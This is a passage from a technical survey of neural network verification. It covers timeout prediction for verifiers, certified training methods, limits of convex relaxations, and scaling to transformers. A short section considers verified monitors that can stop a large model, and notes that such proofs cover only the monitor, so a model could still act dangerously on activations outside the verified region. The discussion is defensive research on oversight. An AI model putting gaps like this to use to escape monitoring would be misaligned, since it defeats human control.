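On average over the 27 pairings, the method caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the queries that the verifier would have solved. Both figures leave out queries solved in the first 10 seconds, before the method made any prediction. The method cut running time by 64%. These averages give every pairing equal weight. Adding up the reported hours gives a larger cut of 77%, from 1,072 GPU hours to 242, while the number of solved queries fell only from 13,348 to 13,307.

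The results varied a lot between pairings:

| Verifier and benchmark | Queries | Timeouts | Timeouts caught | Solvable queries stopped | Time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, vision transformer | 500 | 249 | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Oval, larger fully connected | 947 | 560 | 99% | 7% | 4% |
| α,β-CROWN, smaller fully connected | 960 | 92 | 95% | 0% | 70% |
| VeriNet, Marabou | 500 | 324 | 95% | 53% | 12% |
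| α,β-CROWN, larger convolutional | 929 | 11 | 43% | 0% | 68% |
| α,β-CROWN, smaller convolutional | 980 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Oval, smaller convolutional | 980 | 22 | 9% | 0% | 100% |

The forests predicted timeouts poorly for the two convolutional networks, which classify handwritten digits, because there were few timeouts to train on. Oval timed out on only 22 queries for the smaller network, and the forests missed almost all of them.

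The Marabou benchmark, which shares its name with a verifier, had many timeouts but few slow successes. Most of the queries that each verifier solved took at most 10 seconds, and only 11 to 15 took longer. The forests for VeriNet stopped about half of its slower queries before they were solved, so it lost 8 of its 176 answers.

Accuracy can be misleading on such a benchmark. For α,β-CROWN on Marabou, the forests correctly classified 99% of the queries that ran past 10 seconds. But at least 95% of those queries were timeouts, so a rule that stopped every run at 10 seconds would have been right at least 95% of the time. The forests still did better, stopping only one run that would have produced an answer, while the rule would have stopped at least 11. Kaulen and colleagues measured the time saved against the full 600-second limit, and a shorter fixed limit would have been a harder baseline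 to beat.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower θ saves more time and loses more answers. These are the totals over all 27 pairings:

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1,072 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 242 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 506 |

Lowering θ from 0.99 to 0.9 saves 117 hours and loses 79 answers, or about an hour and a half for each answer lost. In that time a verifier could run nine other queries to their full time limit, so a user with a long queue would probably do better with 0.9. Lowering θ further to 0.5 saves only about nine minutes for each additional answer lost.

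A user who wants to know what share of images a network classifies robustly has a reason to keep θ high. Each mistaken stop leaves undecided an image that the verifier would have resolved, and these mistakes probably occur mostly on the harder images.

### What the method knows, and when

The method makes its first prediction after the verifier has run for 10 seconds with a data-centre GPU and 28 processor cores. By then, the verifier has already attacked the network and computed its first bounds. The forests often need much longer. The reported hours imply that α,β-CROWN ran for about 20 seconds on each timeout in the Marabou benchmark before the method stopped it, but for nearly four minutes on each timeout for the smaller fully connected network.

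Training also takes verifier time, which the 64% does not include. Running Oval on all 947 queries of the larger fully connected network took 95 hours. Someone with no earlier results would spend about 76 hours on the four-fifths of the queries used for training. The forests would then cut the time for the remaining fifth from 19 hours to less than one, a saving of only 19% over the whole set. The method saves a larger share when many more queries about the same network follow, or if a much smaller training set is enough.

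Each forest learned from one verifier's runs on one network, so the tests measure how well it predicts timeouts for new images, but not how well it would predict them for another network, especially a larger one.

A new release of the verifier can also make the training data out of date. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed Marabou and α,β-CROWN to test the effects of possible splits before choosing the next one, which let them solve up to 57% more queries. A forest trained on the older versions would predict timeouts for some of the queries that the new versions can solve.

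### Which features matter

Kaulen and colleagues removed one feature at a time and repeated the experiments. For all three verifiers, the measurements of the search tree mattered most. Without the number of branches or the current lower bound, for example, the method took much longer to recognise α,β-CROWN's timeouts. The bounds from the first relaxations helped mainly at the early checkpoints.

The number of unstable neurons mattered little, although Li and Nguyen had shown that adding unstable neurons slows verifiers down. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this is because the number limits the depth of the complete search tree, which no verifier could finish in 600 seconds. Another likely reason is that all queries in a benchmark concern the same network, so the number varies less than it does between networks. Removing one feature can also understate its importance when other features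 carry similar information.

They report no test of static features alone, so it is unclear how well the same forests could predict timeouts before a run. There is some reason for optimism, because static features were the most influential on the two fully connected networks, where α,β-CROWN starts by spending up to 240 seconds on mixed-integer programming. Without the attack margin, the method was slower and lost answers. The Difficulty Profile of Troxell and colleagues would also suit forecasting before a run, but nobody appears to have trained a timeout model on it.

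### Predicting the running time itself

Kaulen and colleagues also trained a forest to predict the running time from the features at 10 seconds. They scored it by R² and by the rank correlation between the predicted and true times. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Benchmark, with α,β-CROWN | R² | Rank correlation |
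|---|---|---|
| Smaller fully connected | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Larger fully connected | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Smaller convolutional | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Marabou | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Larger convolutional | −8.10 | −0.37 |

On the larger convolutional network, α,β-CROWN solved only one query after the first 10 seconds, so there was almost nothing to learn from. The good scores also need some caution, because the data record a timeout as 600 seconds and a forest can score well partly by recognising timeouts, as the SAT models could.

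Kaulen and colleagues judged these predictions too unreliable for practical use. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), includes the same study and concludes that precise running times seem impossible to predict for new queries, but that timeouts can be predicted reliably. Timeouts are easier because the model only has to predict whether a query will exceed the 600-second limit, and on benchmarks such as Marabou very few queries finish near that limit.

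### When timeouts are rare

A user who sees a query flagged as a timeout wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct. This depends on how common timeouts are. If a share p of the queries would time out, and the error rates are the averages above, the share of correct flags is

0.84p / (0.84p + 0.05(1 − p)).

For 1,000 queries that are still running after 10 seconds, this gives:

| Queries that would time out | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
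|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 336 | 30 | 92% |
| 50 (5%) | 42 | 47.5 | 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16.8 | 49 | 26% |
| 10 (1%) | 8.4 | 49.5 | 15% |

With 400 timeouts, the forest's correct flags save up to 55 hours, and 30 answers are lost to wrong flags. With only 20 timeouts, the correct flags save less than three hours, and 49 answers are lost. The same forest is therefore very useful on the first set of queries and harmful on the second. In practice, its error rates would probably also be worse when timeouts are rare, because it would have few examples of them to train on.

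The share p has to be measured among the queries still running at the first checkpoint, because a short initial run removes many of the queries that could cause false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 queries would time out and the verifier solves 900 within 10 seconds. Only 80 solvable queries remain for the forest to flag by mistake. It then flags about 4 of them and 17 of the 20 timeouts, so 81% of its flags are correct.

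α,β-CROWN's results on the smaller convolutional network are a real case of rare timeouts. Only one of the 980 queries timed out. The method caught it but also stopped ten solvable queries, so one flag in 11 was correct. All this saved about 16 minutes of GPU time.

Low timeout rates also occur in interpretability research. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to prove guarantees about circuits, which are parts of a network that account for some of its behaviour. With a limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, between 1% and 1.6% of queries timed out on three image datasets, and 5% on a fourth dataset, TaxiNet. Early stopping would save little time here. Even if a forest correctly predicted every timeout after 10 seconds, it would save only 35 seconds per timeout, or about six minutes per 1,000 queries at a timeout rate of 1%.

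### Predictions from the first node of the search

Kareem's models come closer to predicting timeouts in advance, because they use no measurements from beyond the root of the search tree. Kareem used the verifier MIPVerify, which turns each query into a mixed-integer program for the commercial solver Gurobi. The main experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, ε = 0.1 and a time limit of 9,600 seconds.

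Kareem compared two sets of features. Hutter and colleagues had used the first for mixed-integer programs in general. The second came from the open-source solver SCIP and had 363 features after constants and duplicates were removed. Some of these describe the mixed-integer program, and others record what SCIP does while it processes the root node.

A random forest predicted Gurobi's running time with an error of 0.69 using the SCIP features and 0.92 using the static features. Kareem compares these with errors below 0.5 in earlier work on mixed-integer programs. If Kareem's errors are also in log₁₀ of the running time, the predictions were typically wrong by factors of about 5 and 8. With the SCIP features, the forest predicted one group of queries well, but no such group appeared when Kareem used only the static features. Observing the solver's behaviour even briefly therefore seems to add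 information that the description of the query lacks.

The forest predicted timeouts from the SCIP features with 84% accuracy. Always predicting "no timeout" would have given 73% accuracy, since 27% of the queries timed out. The F1 score, which combines the share of timeouts caught with the share of timeout predictions that were correct, was 0.67. If this score refers to the timeout class, the forest caught about 60% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other queries. These rates are clearly worse than Kaulen and colleagues' averages, though the verifier, network and time limit were all different.

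Kareem had more success predicting the answer. Among queries that Gurobi solved, a forest with SCIP features correctly predicted whether the property was true 98% of the time, compared with 89% for always predicting "true". Some of this accuracy may be spurious, as it was in the early work on predicting satisfiability. The forest's most important features included the number of solutions that SCIP had found, and a solution to one of these mixed-integer programs is a counterexample, so in some cases SCIP had probably already refuted the property. Kareem suggests using confident predictions to skip easy queries, but notes that this could make the verifier unsound. A wrong prediction would then count as a proof, whereas a wrong timeout prediction only leaves a solvable query unanswered.

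### Choosing a solver's settings

The running time of a mixed-integer query depends strongly on the solver's settings. König and other researchers at Leiden University tuned 62 of Gurobi's settings for verification. They found one configuration that solved a query 500 times faster than the default but timed out on another query that the default could solve. No single configuration significantly improved the average running time.

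They therefore ran four configurations in parallel and took the first answer. On the network that Kareem later used, 15.0% of queries timed out, compared with 17.7% for the default settings with the same number of processor cores and total time. This approach requires no predictions, but it wastes three of the four runs on every query.

Kareem tried to avoid this waste by predicting which of the four configurations would be fastest, as SATzilla does for SAT solvers, but the selector chose the fastest one for only about 30% of the queries. On average, it was slower than using the single best configuration throughout, by 1% to 8% of the time that perfect selection would have saved. When Kareem gave it the true running times as features, it achieved 99% of that saving, so the problem was the features rather than the selection program.

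The possible gain was also small. With each timeout counted as ten times the limit, the best single configuration averaged 16,483 seconds, and a perfect selector would have averaged 14,831, which is 10% less. A model whose predictions are typically off by a factor of five cannot reliably rank four configurations that usually take similar times.

Choosing between tuned configurations of a verifier does not always help. Cotino (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, found no benefit from combining different configurations of the verifier nnenum on digit images.

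### Learning from earlier queries

A user who asks many similar questions about one network can predict the next running time from the last few. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, did this in VeeP, a program that verifies robustness to changes in features such as brightness or hue. A change in brightness is a single number, so VeeP can divide the range of changes into intervals and submit each one to a fast incomplete verifier. The verifier fails on intervals that are too wide, but very narrow intervals waste time because there are so many of them.

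Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen observed that the verifier's running time grew roughly exponentially with the width δ of the interval, once the network or the interval was large enough. The amount of brightness range proved per second is then

V(δ) = αδe^(−βδ),

which is greatest at δ = 1/β. For example, suppose that an interval of width 0.01 took 2 seconds and one of width 0.02 took 4. The time doubles with every 0.01, so β = ln 2/0.01 ≈ 69 and the best width is about 0.014, which should take 2.7 seconds.

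The verifier must also succeed on the interval. VeeP fits a second curve, a + be^(cδ), to the verifier's lower bounds on the margin for recent intervals. It then chooses the width with the greatest speed among those for which this curve predicts a positive bound. Both fits use only the last two or three intervals and the margin at the point where the next one starts. If the proof fails, VeeP tries a narrower interval.

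With these simple predictions, VeeP took only 1.2 times as long as an ideal procedure that knew the best width at every step. Without a time limit, it was 4.4 times faster than branch and bound and 10.2 times faster than dividing the range into equal parts.

VeeP needs no training set, but its prediction task is easier than that of Kaulen and colleagues. Neighbouring intervals involve the same network and almost the same image, and the incomplete verifier does not branch. In a complete verifier, a slightly wider interval can require a much larger search tree, so recent running times may predict the next one less accurately.

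Elsaleh and colleagues save the conflicts that a complete verifier finds in one query, meaning combinations of neuron phases that it has ruled out, and reuse them to speed up related queries about the same network. The method doesn't predict how long those queries take, and a model trained on runs without this reuse would tend to overestimate their times.

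## Can a network be trained so that its properties are easier to verify?

The developer of a neural network has more freedom than an engineer checking a circuit, who has to solve whatever formula the circuit produces. Many different networks can do the same job, and the training method influences which one results. The two small convolutional networks of Tjeng and colleagues differed only in their training, but one took 3.5 seconds per image to verify and the other took 136. Verification time is therefore partly a design choice, and a developer can train a network for which a query will finish instead of predicting how long the query will take.

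### Keeping neurons on one side of zero

Unstable neurons force a verifier to branch, so one approach is to discourage them during training. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty to the training loss for every neuron. If interval bounds place the neuron's pre-activation between l and u, the penalty is

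−tanh(1 + lu).

The product lu of a neuron's lower and upper bounds is negative if the neuron is unstable and positive if it is stable. The penalty is almost 1 for a range of [−2, 3], 0.46 for [−0.5, 3] and −0.99 for [0.5, 3], so moving a range away from zero during training lowers the penalty. Interval bounds are never narrower than the true range, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron.

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, a strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Milder penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times.

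Making the weights sparse helped even more. With an hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images on an adversarially trained digit network, taking 2,970 seconds on average. Xiao and colleagues then penalised the absolute values of the weights during training and set the smallest weights to zero afterwards. The verifier then proved robustness for 89% of images within two minutes each, and the average time fell to 12 seconds, while accuracy dropped by only 0.2 points. This verifier used mixed-integer programming, which benefits from fewer variables in each constraint, so a verifier based on bound propagation may gain less.

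A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale), the stability penalty raised the share of images with a robustness proof from 7% to 20%. But the share that withstood a strong attack fell from 31% to 27%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 51% to 40%. The penalty mainly reduced the number of images for which the attack failed but the verifier could not prove robustness.

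### Training on a bound

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss itself. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss that any input within ε of a training image can cause, but computing this is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which can be lower than the true worst case. Certified training uses an upper limit instead. If Lᵢ is a lower bound on the correct class's lead over wrong class i, the usual classification loss is at most

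log(1 + Σ e^(−Lᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies each Lᵢ.

The two-neuron network used earlier to show the peak near the robustness radius has a lowest margin of 0.3 at ε = 0.5, but interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −0.7. The loss is 0.55 when computed from an attack that finds the lowest point and 1.10 when computed from the interval bound. Training can reduce the loss computed from the interval bound by raising the true margin or by changing the weights so that the bound is tighter, which makes the network easy to verify.

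Pure IBP training costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix the two losses. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes three of them:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average, (1 − α) times the adversarial loss plus α times the IBP loss.
- CC-IBP averages the margins in the same way and then computes the loss.
- SABR computes interval bounds on a smaller box around an adversarial input.

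The mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but verification remains sound because a verifier still checks the finished network. The best weight, α, varies greatly. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

Two methods from 2026 also use a "teacher", an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. In De Palma's method, the new network copies the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, had it copy the teacher's output probabilities instead. As they lowered the weight of the IBP loss, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising, while the share of images with a robustness proof rose at first and then fell sharply.

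### Why looser bounds train better networks

Networks trained with tighter relaxations have consistently done worse than networks trained with interval bounds, even though interval bounds are looser. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

This can happen with a common linear relaxation that bounds an unstable ReLU's output h from below with a single line. The line is h ≥ z when most of the range of the pre-activation z is positive, and h ≥ 0 when most of it is negative. For the range [−1, 1.01], the relaxation uses h ≥ z, which allows h to be as low as −1. For [−1.01, 1], it uses h ≥ 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the lower bound by 1, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Interval bounds on the same neuron change only from [0, 1.01] to [0,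 1].

According to Melis and colleagues, earlier work by Yuhao Mao and others showed that IBP training also makes interval bounds tighter on the resulting network, while other training methods do not. Verifiers can still use tighter relaxations on the finished network because verification, unlike training, does not require gradients that are easy to follow.

### Functions that relaxations cannot bound exactly

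Another question is whether suitable weights exist. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron is the smallest convex region that contains its graph. For a ReLU, this is the triangle relaxation. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions can be represented by a ReLU network for which a given relaxation is exact.

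Earlier work had found convex, piecewise linear functions of one input for which no network gives exact interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved that tighter relaxations are exact for more functions of one input. With two inputs, however, even the triangle relaxation fails on functions as simple as the maximum. For example, a network can compute

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),

with a and b between 0 and 1. Here a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle limits the ReLU's output to (a − b + 1)/2 and the maximum to (a + b + 1)/2. At a = b = 1 this allows 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Other networks compute the same function, but none of them gives exact bounds on every input box.

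Some relaxations constrain several neurons jointly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these are incomplete too, no matter how much computation they use. They become complete if the verifier may also replace the network with an equivalent one or divide the input set into convex pieces, as branch and bound does. In the example, one split into a ≥ b and a ≤ b makes the neuron stable and the bound exact.

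These theorems probably do not explain why certified training reduces accuracy. A robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not an exact one. And if the limits on exact bounds were the main obstacle, training with interval bounds, which have the strictest limits, should produce the worst networks, but it does not.

### Architectures with built-in bounds

Some architectures guarantee a bound whatever their weights turn out to be. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. If changes to the input are measured by the largest change to any pixel and every class score is 1-Lipschitz, then changing each pixel by at most ε moves each score by at most ε. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so a network is robust at x₀ whenever

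m(x₀) > 2ε.

A network is 1-Lipschitz if all its layers are. This means that if no input changes by more than 0.1, no output does either, so checking robustness to small input changes takes one run of the network and no search. One neuron suitable for such layers outputs the largest absolute difference between any of its inputs and the corresponding weight, plus a bias.

The time needed to verify such a network is known in advance, and only the result is uncertain. However, the test is incomplete, because a network can be robust at an image even when its margin there is below 2ε.

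A linear program can find the lowest output of an input-convex network, so such a network would suit a monitor that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. If the dangerous inputs form a region with flat sides, one linear program can prove that the monitor raises an alarm on all of them.

A limitation of an input-convex monitor is that the inputs without an alarm always form a convex set. If safe temperatures lie near 10 and near 30 degrees, the monitor has to accept 20 degrees as well or raise false alarms on one of the safe groups. Froese and colleagues cite a 2025 result that input-convex networks can compute a slightly wider range of functions if each neuron outputs the larger of two linear functions instead of using a ReLU.

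### The price in accuracy

Researchers usually report two numbers for these methods. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for the best settings of four training methods. The table compares some of their results with others, including SortNet's, which is a 1-Lipschitz architecture. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

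| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (De Palma's teachers) | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 17.4 |
| IBP, published in 2021 | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| IBP, retuned in 2026 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
| SABR, retuned in 2026 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
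| De Palma | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

The certified accuracies in the first row come from only the first 500 test images, because verifying adversarially trained networks takes so long.

Ordinary networks have scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. The best standard accuracies for certified training in the table are at least 13 percentage points lower at ε = 2/255 and at least 39 points lower at ε = 8/255. Some of this difference comes from the small seven-layer architecture that most of these experiments use. On that architecture, standard accuracy is about 6 points lower with certified training than with adversarial training at the smaller radius, and about 22 points lower at the larger one.

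In return, certified training leaves far fewer images undecided. At ε = 2/255, De Palma's adversarially trained network withstood a standard set of attacks on 73% of images, but the verifier proved robustness for only about 1%, leaving roughly 72% undecided. The network with certified training withstood the attacks on 71% of images, and the verifier proved robustness for 65%, leaving 6% undecided.

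The gap has narrowed at small radii. CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones, reached 71.5% standard accuracy and 54.0% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 when it was published in 2020. The best networks now reach about 82% and 64%. But retuning CROWN-IBP on a newer architecture raised its accuracies to 76.8% and 59.9%, so about half of the improvement did not require a new method. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that newer methods lost much of their claimed advantage once older ones were properly tuned.

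There has been little progress at ε = 8/255. Plain IBP with good settings reaches 35.4% certified accuracy, and the best ReLU network reaches 35.8%. SortNet reaches 40.4%, but it does much worse than the ReLU networks on the other two benchmarks.

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, every method's results at ε = 2/255 got worse.

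### Certified accuracy is not the same as speed

A network with higher certified accuracy can take longer to verify. De Palma estimated that verification on all CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255 would take about 30 hours for the network trained with a teacher, compared with 20 hours for the one trained by the same method without a teacher. At ε = 8/255, the network trained with a teacher needed only three hours. A larger radius usually makes queries harder, but this network had been trained with 50 times as much weight on the interval bounds.

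The ranking of training methods also depends on how long the verifier runs. Kaulen and colleagues retrained three CIFAR-10 networks with published settings and checked them at ε = 2/255 using quick bounds without branching. The second column of results gives the published certified accuracies for these methods. Those for MTL-IBP and SABR come from complete verifiers.

| Training method | Quick bounds | Originally published |
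|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.1% | 63.2% |
| SABR | 46.3% | 62.8% |

The oldest of the three methods works best with quick bounds. The newer ones depend on branch and bound for much of their certified accuracy, which makes it uncertain again which queries will finish. Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing certified training methods that produce networks verifiable with little compute, instead of relying on ever longer time limits. Reducing their limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total time for the MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, without changing which settings gave the best trade-offs.

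A model that predicts timeouts across many networks should therefore include the training method and the weight of the interval bounds among its features, both of which are known before the first query. A model fitted only to adversarially trained networks would probably predict far too many timeouts for networks with certified training.

### Large models and small components

Developers of large models have strong reasons not to train them this way. A company that competes on what its models can do would have to give up a visible part of that ability for a guarantee about tiny changes to the input. On a version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's network had a standard accuracy of 28%, compared with 40% for its adversarially trained teacher, and a certified accuracy of only 14%. Certified training also takes longer. On CIFAR-10 it took about four and a half hours, compared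 with 37 minutes for adversarial training, partly because adversarial training went through the data fewer times. These benchmarks all consist of images, and De Palma expects other difficulties with other kinds of data, such as language.

Only a small part of the system may need to be verifiable. A developer could train the large model normally and use certified training only for a monitor that can stop it, or for a simple controller that takes over in an emergency. Such components can have few inputs and a narrow task, and certified training reduces accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the network of Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 98.5% and a standard accuracy of 99.25%, compared with a standard accuracy of 99.47% for its teacher.

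Even a small loss of accuracy can matter for a monitor that runs constantly. At ε = 0.3, accuracy on digits fell by 0.58 percentage points. A drop of that size would mean 5,800 more mistakes a day for a monitor that checks a million inputs daily.

The proof also covers only the component. Suppose a monitor reads the internal activations of a large model, and a verifier proves that the monitor detects every pattern within ε of a known dangerous one. The large model might still behave dangerously with activations much further from any known dangerous pattern. Ruling this out would require a proof about the large model itself, or a system designed so that the monitor can prevent harm without relying on those activations.

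Some monitors would also need a proof for each new input before the system acts on it. De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to do this in real time. Interval bounds or a 1-Lipschitz network would be fast enough, since they need only about one or two runs of the monitor. The system would still need a safe fallback for every input they fail to certify.

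## Do predictions made on small networks hold for larger ones?

Researchers can measure running times only on networks that verifiers can already handle, so any forecast for a much larger network is an extrapolation. The forests that predicted timeouts within a benchmark avoided this problem because each was trained on earlier queries about the same network.

### How large are the networks that verifiers handle?

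The annual contest shows current limits most clearly. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, according to Ladner and colleagues. It proved 1,982 properties, refuted 1,182 and left 6% of the queries unsolved. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks. A network's parameters are its weights and biases.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
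|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
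| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGG16 is about 1,900 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 property and failed on 77 of the 200 transformer queries. Part of this difference comes from the choice of queries. Some VGG16 queries change only one pixel, and the time limit for VGG16 averaged 20 minutes. The transformer queries change every pixel, have a limit of 100 seconds, and leave out images that a quick relaxation can settle.

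The unsolved share of 6% also depends on which benchmarks the contest includes. The sentence classifiers supply almost a third of the queries, and without them the unsolved share would be 9%. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the queries in those benchmarks may have little in common with the ones that the developer of a large model would ask.

Many of the solved queries needed no branching search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, only runs an attack and then computes bounds once. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Forecasts of running time therefore matter mostly for properties that are true.

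### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to let each position in the input draw on the others. Attention multiplies computed values by one another, so a verifier needs relaxations for more than ReLUs. The contest's two transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard type of layer, because transformers are difficult to verify. The property to verify is that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 never alters the model's answer.

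Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This result needs an independent check. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this one contains almost no queries with known counterexamples, so a program that certified every query would get the same score.

Proofs about language systems usually cover only a component. In the contest's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The verifier examines only the small classifier that receives 30 of these numbers and decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each query, the verifier tries to prove that the classifier recognises everything in the smallest box containing the embeddings of a set of paraphrases.

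Neither a proof nor a counterexample translates directly into a claim about sentences. A new paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, so the 662 refuted properties do not show that 662 sentences have a paraphrase the classifier misclassifies.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention scores in the first two of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Attention scores determine how much one position draws on another. The tests covered 480 queries per layer, from five text samples, 12 attention heads and eight positions. Verification took about one second per sample in the first layer. For the larger GPT-2 medium, the tests covered 384 queries from three samples. These proofs can support a claim about how part of the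 model works, but they do not establish limits on its output.

Another method, bounded model checking, examines what a system can do within a fixed number of steps. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies it to generated text. Its guarantees cover only the prompts and lengths checked. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check one at a time.

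The whole transformers in the contest have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Forecasting from these transformers to the largest models would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger models, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses it with methods that developers already use to split large models across processors. These methods could make it possible to compute bounds for a larger model, but they would not stop a search tree from growing exponentially.

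Verification scales better when the guarantee is weaker. For example, the verifier NNV can handle larger networks and input sets in a mode whose guarantees hold only with a certain probability. The remaining probability may include the rare but catastrophic failures that a safety team is worried about.

### How SAT researchers extrapolate

SAT researchers have a standard way to test whether a solver's running time will keep following the same curve:

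1. Generate many formulas at each of several small sizes, and record the median running time at each size.
2. Fit a polynomial curve, anᵇ, and an exponential curve, acⁿ, to the medians.
3. Use each curve to predict the medians at larger sizes. Repeat the fit on random resamples of the data to get a range for each prediction.
4. Run the solver at those larger sizes, and reject a curve if the measured medians fall outside its range.

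Holger Hoos proposed this method in 2009. In 2015, Zongxu Mu and Hoos applied it to random 3-SAT at the satisfiability threshold. The median running time grew polynomially for three local-search solvers and exponentially for three backtracking solvers. The polynomial growth is only for satisfiable formulas, because local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

Medians are useful here because, unlike averages, they can be calculated exactly even when some runs time out, as long as fewer than half of the runs at that size do.

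Predictions of the answer can also hold for larger problems. The simple tree that Xu and colleagues trained on 100-variable formulas still did better than guessing on formulas with 600 variables.

### Two curves through the same data

The last step of the method matters because we often cannot distinguish the two kinds of curve using only small sizes. Suppose we measure a verifier's median running time on queries with 60 to 100 unstable neurons. The table compares a cubic curve with an exponential curve that matches it at 60 and 100.

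| Unstable neurons | Cubic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.6 s | 21.6 s |
| 70 | 34.3 s | 31.7 s |
| 80 | 51.2 s | 46.5 s |
| 90 | 72.9 s | 68.2 s |
| 100 | 100 s | 100 s |
| 200 | 13 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 3 billion years |

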